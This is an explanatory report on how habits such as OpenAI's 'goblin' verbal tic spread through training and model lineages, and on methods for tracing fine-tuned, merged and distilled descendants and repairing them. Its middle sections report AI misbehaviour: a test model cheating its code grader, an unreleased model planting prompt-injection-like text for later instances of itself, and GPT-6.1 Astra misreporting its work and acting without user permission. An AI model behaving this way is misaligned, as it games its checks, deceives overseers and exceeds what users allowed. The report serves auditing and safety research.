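OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for the check to include them. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. The words usually appeared in metaphors. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) quotes a later answer that blamed trouble with a presentation on "the little formatting goblins". OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming.

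GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise a few months later, and this time the company found a lead. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. One of these, "Nerdy", worked through a system prompt that described a playful, enthusiastic mentor and called for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did:

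(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The concentration of the mentions, and their increase from one model to the next, led OpenAI to suspect the reinforcement learning that taught its models to adopt a chosen personality. If the models had picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. The Nerdy prompt explains some of the concentration, but a prompt alone would not cause the increase.

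The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from this training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. Comparing within a task matters because answers to a question about fantasy novels are likely to mention goblins whatever the reward. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

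Answers with goblins in them may also have been more playful in other ways, so the audit doesn't establish whether the words themselves or the playfulness raised their scores. Training would spread the words in either case, because it makes everything in a high-scoring answer more probable. The 76.2 per cent figure doesn't measure the size of the advantage, but even a small one can add up. If each round of training multiplied the odds of a goblin by 1.05, fifty rounds would multiply them by more than 11.

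### How reused answers can multiply a habit

OpenAI attributes the growing use of "goblin" across several models to a feedback loop. The company rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to mention goblins, so training makes such answers more likely. OpenAI then uses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model trained on these examples uses the word more readily, so any further training with the same reward starts with the word already more common.

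A simple calculation shows what the reuse adds. Let q be the number of goblin mentions per 10,000 answers from one model, and q₀ the number in training examples from other sources. If a share m of the next model's examples are reused answers, and the reward multiplies the rate by a, the next model's rate is

q′ = a[(1 − m)q₀ + mq].

In an invented example, if q and q₀ both start at 1 and a is 3, every later model has a rate of 3 without reuse. If half the examples are reused answers, the next three models have rates of 3, 6 and 10.5, so a habit can keep growing even when the reward doesn't change.

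OpenAI's evidence for the reuse is that it searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used as the same kind of tic, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI does not say how many examples there were or which model wrote them, and it reports no experiment that trained a model without them. The loop is a plausible explanation for the growth, but it is unknown how much came from reused answers and how much from the reward.

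### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI gave the reward only for answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came in responses written without it. To find out why, the investigators tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose under the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

The same weights produce answers with and without the Nerdy prompt, so training on one kind can change the other. We would expect the similar proportions if training raised the word's score by the same amount in both settings. A model converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so adding c to the score of a rare word multiplies its probability by about eᶜ. With c = 1.1, the probability roughly triples. For example, it might rise from 1 to 3 per cent under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01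 to 0.03 per cent elsewhere. The habit would be much harder to notice outside Nerdy, even though it grew by the same factor.

Habits don't always spread like this. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit in small models. They had Qwen3-4B answer ordinary requests as a nerdy, playful mentor who always mentions a goblin. They then fine-tuned models on the answers under various system prompts, including the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and tested each model under the other prompts too. In one set of tests, they trained models under three such persona prompts, with or without an earlier round of goblin training that used no system prompt.

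| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt (%) | Mentions under other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Models trained only under a persona prompt rarely mentioned goblins under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays when not told otherwise, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. If so, a habit should spread more widely when training changes the default persona than when it uses a very different one. To test this, they measured how far each system prompt moved a model's activations from their usual values before fine-tuning. Across four habits, training under prompts that moved activations further tended to produce habits that spread less to other prompts, with an average correlation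 of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt close to the default, a Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under others.

If this explanation applies to OpenAI's models, reusing goblin answers in the general SFT data may have taught the models the habit as part of their default persona, so that later Nerdy rewards strengthened it everywhere. But OpenAI's models are much larger, and the reward acted through reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more easily. In Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, a model given a programmer's prompt learned to cheat the program that graded its code. It cheated in 49.8 per cent of answers under that prompt, 41.8 per cent with no system prompt and 53.6 per cent when the prompt told it not to cheat. The habit spread without any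 earlier training on cheating, although a programmer's prompt may be closer to the default persona than a nerdy mentor's is.

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to confine a habit to the prompt used in training. Like liminal training, their method penalises the model for drifting from the original, but only on answers given without a system prompt. In the models trained as helpful assistants, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent in Qwen and from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent in Llama, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. A developer could use this penalty when training a new personality, without knowing in advance which odd habits the personality will have.

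### The correction and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total goblin mentions in ChatGPT would have fallen by about 66 per cent. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples that contained creature words.

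The earlier calculation suggests why both changes to the training helped. If the company removes the reward after the third model, so that a falls from 3 to 1, the rate drops from 10.5 to 5.75 in the next model and 3.4 in the one after, because the reused answers still mention goblins. Also removing the word from those answers lowers the next model's rate to 0.5. The calculation assumes that a model learns the word only from examples that contain it, which may be too optimistic given how often filtering failed in the experiments with Gemini and Gemma.

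These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI never offered the model with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's system prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. TidBITS quotes an Ars Technica passage that says the prohibition appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

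The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no effect where nobody includes it. Gizmodo described the chat logs of Barron Roth, a Google employee who ran GPT-5.5 in agents outside Codex. At least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a day, roughly where a person might write "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, partly confirmed that this problem was the reason for the instruction. In early May, after OpenAI had published its findings, the TidBITS writer was still getting mentions of spreadsheet goblins and filesystem goblins from ChatGPT, and added a personal instruction against them.

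OpenAI's published figures end with GPT-5.5, so they don't show whether the changes kept the goblin habit out of later models. Other verbal habits have appeared since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described unprompted swearing in August 2026, which the writer's colleagues and people on Reddit had also noticed. Such reports can start an investigation, as the complaints about GPT-5.1 did, but they can't show how common a habit is.

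### The records behind the trace

People outside OpenAI had also tried to explain the goblins. Arena, a site where users compare models, searched its traffic and confirmed that GPT models had used creature words more over time. Its users' conversations with GPT-5.5 included no instruction against using such words. The traffic did not show why the habit had grown, and guesses ranged from programmers' slang to human raters who liked goblins. The blogger Scott Alexander came close to the actual cause by suggesting that training had exaggerated some raters' approval of goblin imagery.

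*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of tests by someone who had access only to the models. When asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It also mentioned no goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The tester took the results as evidence against human feedback in training as the cause, and a commenter then posted a link to OpenAI's explanation. The tests were poorly suited to detecting the habit, which mostly appeared as metaphors in answers about other subjects. Ten replies per question were also too few to detect a word that appears in, for example, one answer in several hundred.

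OpenAI's investigators needed both four kinds of records and control over how the company trained its next model. Someone who makes a derivative of another company's model has only some of these.

| What OpenAI had | What it used this for | What the maker of a derivative has |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Measuring the rise and linking it to Nerdy | Conversations with the derivative |
| Outputs from training | Comparing mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt | Outputs from its own training |
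| Reward scores | Finding the reward that favoured creature words | Scores from its own training, if it used any |
| Training datasets | Finding creature words in GPT-5.5's examples | Its own data, including answers from a teacher |
| Control of the next model | Removing the reward and filtering the data | Control of its own next version only |

If Larch, the private model in the earlier example, had a similar habit, a developer who bought its answers could count the mentions of goblins and delete the answers containing them before training. But the developer could not discover which of Larch's rewards had favoured the word, or stop Larch's maker from using that reward again, so the next batch of answers might well have the same problem. The hospital group that downloaded Alder would have even less to examine, because it has only the weights and its own discharge letters. If its model mentioned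 goblins and the letters did not, the group could reasonably suspect Alder but could not trace the habit any further back.

The goblin habit was also harmless and unusually easy to trace. A computer can count a word in millions of answers with little computation. It can just as easily sort training outputs by whether they contain the word, which the reward audit depended on. Many dispositions that are more serious have no such marker. For example, in tests of agents on coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. To count such cases, a grader has to work out what the user wanted and compare it with what the agent did. An audit of rewards would need the same judgement for every training output, and any mistakes by the grader would make the results less reliable.

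OpenAI now has a policy of reporting misaligned behaviour whether or not it has found the cause or a remedy. It disclosed six incidents under this policy in September 2026, according to Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*. One involved an unreleased model that summarised its work during long tasks so that a later instance of itself could continue. In 27 cases during training, the summaries contained what amounted to prompt injections, meaning text that manipulates a model by posing as instructions.

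Later that month the company used its control over releases more drastically, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had become worse in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The cancellation also kept outside developers from training on the model's answers. OpenAI could not prevent this with the goblins, because users had been collecting answers from the affected models for months by the time it found the cause.

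## Identifying undeclared parents on Hugging Face

OpenAI could trace the goblin habit because it had trained every model involved and kept the records. Someone who finds a flaw in a published model such as Alder must work out which of the three million models on Hugging Face descend from it. Uploaders declare some of these relationships, and researchers can recover many others by comparing weights, unless someone has disguised them. Identifying distilled students requires a different kind of test.

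### Declared parents

The obvious place to start is the base model entry on each model's page. Users can filter the hub by this entry to find models made from a given parent, according to Hugging Face. Repeating the search for each child would give the grandchildren, and so on. But uploaders don't have to fill in the entry or even write a model card, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. Staff and volunteers have added some missing entries by hand. In *Add base_model metadata*, for example, an employee with the username davanstrien proposed the entry for another user's model, and the change was accepted.

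Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30 per cent of models on Hugging Face named a parent. They estimated that over 60 per cent of the hub's family tree was unknown, mainly because so few models named one. These figures overstate the number of missing parents, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to name.

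Even moderate gaps in declared parentage compound over generations. Suppose that of every 100 models, 40 have no parent, 30 declare one and 30 leave it out. Half of the 60 derivatives then have an undeclared parent. If the omissions are independent, someone following declared links from Alder would find half of its children, a quarter of its grandchildren and an eighth of its great-grandchildren.

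Parent models can also disappear from the hub. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 source models, of which 1,612 were no longer there. One of them, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, had left 3,038 broken references. The overall share of models without documentation is harder to measure. Horwitz and colleagues report that over 60 per cent of models have no model card, whereas *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) puts the figure at just over 31 per cent for March 2025.

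### Recognising a family by its weights

The closeness that lets people average fine-tunes of one base also identifies them as a family. A child matches its parent almost number for number, while separately trained models do not. Horwitz and colleagues measure the distance between models i and j as

D = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

and use a standard clustering program to group models that are close together. Each group should contain the descendants of one pretrained model. They usually needed the weights of only 100 randomly chosen units per model.

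Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA tool also works from a sample. A model file in the most common format starts with an index of where each table of weights is stored. The tool reads the index, then downloads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each table it samples. It calculates the blocks' positions from the table's function, layer and size, so it always samples the same positions in models of the same shape. This makes the cosine similarity of the samples a good estimate of the similarity of the full tables. For a model with seven billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes, which takes around two minutes.

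Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose makers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models they scored, and none of 107 unrelated pairs reached the threshold for reporting a match. Because they tested so few unrelated pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3 per cent.

Even a much lower rate of false matches would be a problem in a search of the whole hub. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried an earlier test that compares only two models' outputs. It recognised 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. If Alder had 500 descendants among 3.2 million models, a test with those error rates would find about 456 of them, along with some 1,300 unrelated models. Only about a quarter of the matches would be correct. An investigator could narrow these down by ruling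 out models with a different number or size of layers, then comparing the weights of the rest.

### Which model came first

The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a parent from its child. Direction matters when a flaw first appears partway down the tree. If the hospital group introduced a flaw in Alder-Clinic, the radiology firm's model may have inherited it, but Alder and Alder-Code should not have it, even though all four models would look closely related.

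Upload dates are a good guide to which of two related models is the parent. In more than 400,000 documented relationships, Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent had the earlier date 99.73 per cent of the time. They also found that 99.41 per cent of quantized models had no children, so their program never chooses a quantized model as a parent.

The nearest model may still be a sibling. If a developer fine-tunes Alder ten times with slightly different settings, the ten models may be closer to one another than to Alder. Ten copies saved during a single training run instead form a chain, in which each copy is the parent of the next. To tell these patterns apart, the program checks whether models with similar weights also have similar upload dates, as they would in a chain. It recovered 79, 80 and 85 per cent of the relationships in three model families, compared with 19 to 51 per cent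 for an earlier method.

Upload dates don't help if someone deletes a parent and uploads it again later. The method in *Witness Overlap* uses only weights. To decide which of two related models is the parent, it uses a third model from the same family, called the witness. For each of the two models, it takes the vector from that model's weights to the other's and the vector from that model's weights to the witness's, then calculates the cosine of the angle between them. The model with the smaller cosine should be the parent.

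For example, suppose Alder is at (0, 0), Alder-Clinic at (1, 0) and Alder-Code, the witness, at (0, 1). From Alder, the arrows to the two fine-tunes are at right angles, so the cosine is 0. From Alder-Clinic, the arrow to Alder is (−1, 0) and the arrow to Alder-Code is (−1, 1). Both point at least partly back towards Alder, so the cosine is higher, at about 0.71. In real language models, Li and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child.

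The general condition depends on the cosine ρ between the two fine-tunes' changes and on λ, the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. From the parent the cosine is ρ, and from the child it is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

This is larger than ρ, as the method requires, when ρ is less than λ/2. The method therefore fails when the child has barely changed or when the child and the witness changed in similar ways. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.06, the cosine is 0.06 from the parent and 0.04 from the child, so the method would choose the wrong model.

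Li and colleagues tested 176 language models from 16 families. They measured the overlap in two ways, from the full change in weights and from the 16 main directions of that change in each table of weights. The ranges below cover both.

| Pair tested | Direction correct with one witness (%) | With all available witnesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parent and child | 93.5 to 95.3 | 99.4 to 100 |
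| Base model and a merge of two descendants | 95.7 to 97.0 | 97.5 to 100 |
| Parent and child, whole family quantized to 8 bits | 93.1 to 97.0 | 100 |
| Parent and child, only the child quantized | 99.3 | 100 |

Two earlier methods, which examine each model without a witness, got the direction right for 74 and 77 per cent of ordinary pairs. The quantization tests covered only three to five model families. Li and colleagues converted the rounded weights back to an ordinary format before comparing them.

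The figures in the table apply when the investigator already knows that the two models are parent and child. When Li and colleagues had to distinguish such pairs from siblings, their average accuracy across the two kinds of pair fell to 82.4 per cent. They also checked their results against what uploaders had declared. Models with undeclared parents may be harder to trace, especially if the uploader had a reason to hide the parent.

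### The ingredients of a merge

*Witness Overlap* can usually place a merge below its base model, but it cannot name the models that went into it. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate each parent's share from the samples that modelDNA has already collected. If the investigator suspects two parents with samples x₁ and x₂, the sample y from the merge should be close to

y ≈ a x₁ + (1 − a) x₂.

Subtracting x₂ from both sides leaves y − x₂ ≈ a (x₁ − x₂). The value of a that gives the smallest squared error is

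a = (y − x₂) · (x₁ − x₂) / ‖x₁ − x₂‖².

Suppose three sampled weights are (1.03, 0.99, 1.00) in Alder-Clinic, (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) in Alder-Code and (1.019, 0.998, 1.008) in a merge. Then y − x₂ is (0.019, −0.012, −0.012) and x₁ − x₂ is (0.03, −0.02, −0.02). Their dot product is 0.00105 and the squared length of x₁ − x₂ is 0.0017, so a is about 0.62. The true shares were 0.6 and 0.4, and an error of 0.001 in the merge's first weight caused the difference. With half a million weights, such errors mostly cancel out.

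Requiring the shares to add up to 1 is essential because the parents' weights are nearly identical, and a tiny error could otherwise change the estimated shares enormously. Subtracting one parent leaves only the differences between the two, which are much easier to tell apart.

Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method on merges with published recipes. For NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, made from two fine-tunes of Mistral, they estimated overall shares of 0.644 and 0.356. The recipe's proportions vary by layer, and the estimates for the attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with them. For Monarch-7B, which merges three models in shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. If one parent has a flaw, that parent's share gives a rough first estimate of how diluted the flaw is.

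Establishing that a model is a merge is harder. For an ordinary fine-tune, adding an irrelevant second parent reduces the error by about 25 per cent by chance. The tool therefore reports a merge only if a mixture of two parents removes at least 30 per cent of the error left by the best single parent. NeuralPipe passed at 78 per cent, but Monarch reached only 22 per cent, so the tool labelled it ambiguous even though it had estimated each parent's share well.

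The investigator must also supply the right candidates. Bin Adil and Aamir tried the method on a descendant of Monarch with the true parent missing from the list, and the method gave a share of 0.44 to one of the model's grandparents. An investigator could first identify the model's family and then try its members as possible parents. However, if the fine-tunes had similar training, many combinations of them would fit about equally well.

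### Family trees without weights

Some companies offer a fine-tuned model only as an online service. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) reconstruct whole family trees from the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and models fine-tuned from it inherit some of the improvement. For every pair of models, the researchers calculate how much the average log-probability of each task's examples changes from the first model to the second. A true child should improve on its parent at exactly one task, the one its developer trained it on.

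They score each possible parent by taking the largest improvement and subtracting either the second-largest improvement or the largest decline, whichever is greater. Suppose each fine-tune in the hospital example improves its own task by 0.5 and leaves the other unchanged. The score from Alder-Clinic to the radiology model is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because only scan reports improve. The score from Alder to the radiology model is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because both discharge letters and scan reports improve. The score from the radiology model back to Alder-Clinic is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, because scan reports get worse. A standard algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

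Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 trees of seven or nine models. The method found the right parent for 74 per cent of models when they had the original training examples, and for 56 per cent when they used new examples of the same tasks. Guessing that every model was a direct child of the root would have been right for 32 per cent. Weights are far better evidence when they are available. A simple method based on distances between them recovered every link in every tree, although it did not show which of the two linked models was the parent.

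The test conditions were also easier than those on the hub. The researchers knew the root of each tree and all the tasks, no models were missing, and there were no merges. A hospital is unlikely to publish its discharge letters, so an outside investigator would probably have only new examples and might not know the task.

### Disguised models and false claims

Most of these tests compare weights in the same positions, so someone can deliberately disguise a model's parentage by rearranging its internal units. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with its parent's. Rearranging the units doesn't change some other measures, such as the singular values of a table of weights, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. modelDNA records these values too, and Bin Adil and Aamir treat a model as suspicious if its singular values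 match another model's but its individual weights do not. They warn that other researchers have defeated fingerprints once thought robust, and that someone willing to retrain a model extensively could evade their tool.

Li and colleagues found that their method withstood random noise and moderate pruning (setting small weights to zero), but they did not test deliberate tampering. A failed match is therefore less conclusive than a strong one. Changes that aren't meant to hide a model's parent can also prevent a match. For example, modelDNA found no parent for SOLAR-10.7B because the tool does not compare models with different numbers of layers, and SOLAR's developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

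Some uploaders may instead claim a relationship that doesn't exist. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who presents their own model as the parent of another developer's model to gain undeserved credit. Anyone who relied on such a claim to list a flawed model's descendants would warn the wrong people. Shang and colleagues propose that a trusted authority check both kinds of case, obtaining a private model's weights through the courts if necessary.

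### Students of an undeclared teacher

Comparing weights cannot connect Birch to Alder, because the university group copied only Alder's answers. An investigator has to look for Alder's influence in what Birch writes or in how well Birch predicts Alder's text.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take the second approach. They collect text from several possible teachers and measure how well the student predicts it, compared with an earlier model from the student's own line. If ℓ is the average prediction error per token, a teacher's score is

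ℓ(earlier model) − ℓ(student).

The comparison with the earlier model matters because some teachers produce text that any model can predict easily. Suppose a student's error is 0.6 on text from Llama and 1.0 on text from R1, while the earlier model's errors were 0.65 and 1.4. The student predicts Llama's text better, but its error fell by only 0.05 on Llama's text, compared with 0.4 on R1's, so R1 is more likely to be the teacher.

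Rawat and colleagues trained 19 students themselves, and their method picked the right teacher out of four for all of them. For one student, 32 training examples were enough for the right teacher to rank first. They also tested the six students that DeepSeek officially distilled from R1, and another model trained on R1's answers. R1 ranked first among ten candidates for all seven. However, when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method identified none of them. This is a serious limitation because many companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

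In a real investigation, the true teacher may not be among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues therefore report distillation only if the leading candidate is far enough ahead of the next one on two sets of questions. To measure false alarms, they removed the true teacher from the candidates and checked whether the method identified another model as the teacher. They set the required lead using either other students of the same teacher or students of different teachers.

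| True teacher | Students detected | False alarms, lead set with the same teacher | False alarms, lead set with other teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | not tested |

The method worked well for teachers that write out their reasoning, as long as the researchers already had models known to be students of the same teacher. Without such models, it wrongly flagged another model in 5 of 19 cases. It also missed nearly all the students of Llama, which does not reason at length and seems to leave a fainter trace.

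Rawat and colleagues also examined Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released two months after R1. R1 ranked first by a clear margin when they used QwQ's earlier preview version as the reference. They call this result preliminary. If QwQ did learn from R1's answers, it is not independent of R1, although it appears to be in comparisons of censorship.

Another approach is to compare a suspect with models whose training is known. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect resembled. At a significance level of 2 per cent, their test detected every distilled suspect. They tried only one pairing, a Qwen teacher with Llama suspects, so the result may not hold for other models.

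Both methods need the probabilities that the suspect assigns to text chosen by the investigator. Anyone can calculate these from published weights, but a company that sells access to a model may not provide them. The suspect's written answers can be enough if the teacher has a *watermark*, a slight preference for certain tokens that depends on a secret key. Students trained on watermarked text pick up some of this preference. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests for it by comparing the suspect's text with the teacher's under the real key and under decoy keys. With 99 decoys, the real key would give the best match by chance 1 time in 100.

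A watermark can help trace students only if it was in place before anyone collected the teacher's answers. Rawat and colleagues also note that further training can weaken or remove the watermark. Confirming a student's teacher doesn't prove that the student inherited a particular flaw. DeepSeek's official R1 students, for example, censor far less than R1 does, so an investigator would still have to test each student for the flaw.

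### Three disputed models

Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B in September 2024 as a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users could examine both published weights and an online service, but it was unclear whether these were the same model. According to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured much lower scores than Shumer had claimed, and other users found that the model performed more like the older Llama 3. Shumer blamed an error in uploading the weights. New weights also did worse than a private version of the service, according to The Decoder (2024), and Artificial Analysis could not confirm which model it had tested through that service.

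The model had also called itself a variant of Anthropic's Claude in some of the service's answers. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI supplied the training data, said he could not explain these answers either, according to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud*. Some users suspected that the service was passing their questions to Claude. Chaudhary later denied this but confirmed that some of the strange behaviour was reproducible, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report*.

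A model's statement about its identity is weak evidence of its parentage. A model might call itself Claude because it was trained on Claude's answers, or because its training data included web pages that quote Claude. A model might also not name its parent. For example, Conmy's student model, which was distilled from Gemma, could inherit Gemma's distress without calling itself Gemma.

On 4 July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis linking Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how much the attention weights varied in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns. Huawei replied the next day that it had developed and trained the model independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that the analysis was later deleted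 from GitHub.

Bin Adil and Aamir report that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure and known derivatives above 0.9. A correlation of 0.927 is therefore suspicious, but similar designs and training methods might also produce similar patterns. Huawei's code also contained a copyright notice from the Qwen team, according to zhangxinyue (2025). The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which many developers do legitimately, but it is weak evidence of where the weights came from. No neutral party was able to repeat the analysis during the dispute.

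Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a tool like theirs can make, so they accept more missed descendants to get fewer false matches. That is sensible when the question is whether a company copied a rival. Someone looking for models that may have inherited a dangerous flaw might reasonably choose the opposite, since testing an unrelated model for the flaw takes little work and missing a real descendant could leave its users at risk.

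The company Cursor confirmed in March 2026 that it had built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 after users noticed references to Kimi, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. Cursor sells access to Composer 2 without publishing its weights, so outsiders could not have checked them against Kimi's.

Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Flaws in Kimi can still survive that further training intact. Cursor has since started to train new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so a list of Kimi's descendants would have to specify which versions of Composer it covers.

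## Warning about and repairing the descendants of a flawed model

Finding a flawed model's descendants helps only if someone warns their owners and the owners have a working repair. The best evidence on warnings comes from security research. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged, and found that many developers still use them.

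### Warnings that stay on one page

The flagged models appeared in the code of 5,040 public projects on GitHub and in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face. Only 136 of the flagged models had recorded children. The scanner had flagged 43 of these 419 children.

One flagged model, a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 hosted applications, and other people had fine-tuned it into 24 further models. Only four of the 24 used SafeTensors, a file format that stores only numbers. The others kept the parent's riskier format. The scanner had not examined most of the 24, so someone who opened the page of one of them would often have seen no warning.

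These counts don't measure harm, because a mention in code does not prove that anyone ran the model. The flagged model with the most mentions was a dummy that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. But 419 is probably too low, because Nguyen and colleagues found child models through the base model entry, which is voluntary.

The vulnerabilities mostly concern code that can run when software loads a file, not dispositions. But the gap in warnings applies to dispositions too, because a warning appears on one model's page and nothing copies it to the pages of models made from it. The gap is probably wider for dispositions. A scanner can search any child model's file for suspicious code without information about its parent, but no general scanner exists for a tendency to blackmail people or deny historical facts. Someone has to test the child for that particular flaw, and they are unlikely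 to think of it unless they know the parent had it.

If Alder's company does reach the owners, they have several possible repairs.

| Repair | What the original developer supplies | What the derivative's owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Add a weight difference | The difference between the flawed and corrected parent | The derivative's weights |
| Add a trained prefix to each input | The prefix | Software that accepts it |
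| Fine-tune the derivative again | Ideally, examples of correct behaviour | The weights, the examples and some computing |
| Retrain from the corrected parent | The corrected weights | The original fine-tuning data and settings |
| Rebuild on a freshly distilled parent | A new parent, at great expense | The original fine-tuning data and settings |

### Adding the parent's correction to a child

Suppose the company corrects Alder's weights from W to W + c and publishes the difference c. The hospital group adds c to Alder-Clinic's weights and gets W + Δ + c. This takes very little computing, and the company never needs to see the hospital group's model or its discharge letters.

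The owner of an adapter can load it on the corrected Alder, and the maker of a quantized copy can quantize the corrected weights. The owner of a merge of Alder's descendants adds c once, in full, if the flaw came from Alder itself. If the flaw came from Alder-Clinic alone and the merge kept a share a of that model's changes, the owner adds ac instead. A distilled student such as Birch has a different design, so its owner cannot add c and has to retrain it, for example with another teacher's answers to the relevant prompts.

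A correction that works on the parent can still fail on a child. Let b(w) be the strength of the flaw at weights w. To a second-order approximation, the correction's effect on the child differs from its effect on the parent by

[b(W + Δ + c) − b(W + Δ)] − [b(W + c) − b(W)] ≈ ΔᵀHc,

where H records how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. If fine-tuning changed only weights that don't interact with the correction, the difference is zero.

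For example, suppose an early weight x detects a dangerous request and a later weight y turns the detection into a refusal. The flaw's strength is 1 − xy. Alder has x = 0 and y = 1, so the flaw is at full strength, and a correction that raises x to 1 removes it. If the hospital's training has reduced y to 0.4, the same correction lowers the flaw only to 0.6. The child now detects the request but has lost part of the mechanism that turns detection into refusal.

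The distance between the models also matters. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this with a useful skill instead of a correction. They took five versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its pretraining, fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data and added the resulting weight changes to the other versions. These are the results for the final version on a test of school mathematics.

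| Changes added to the final version | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| From midway through the second stage of pretraining | 77.1 |
| From the end of the first stage | 70.3 |
| From the middle of the first stage | 17.3 |
| From early in the first stage | 19.6 |
| Its own fine-tuning | 75.5 |

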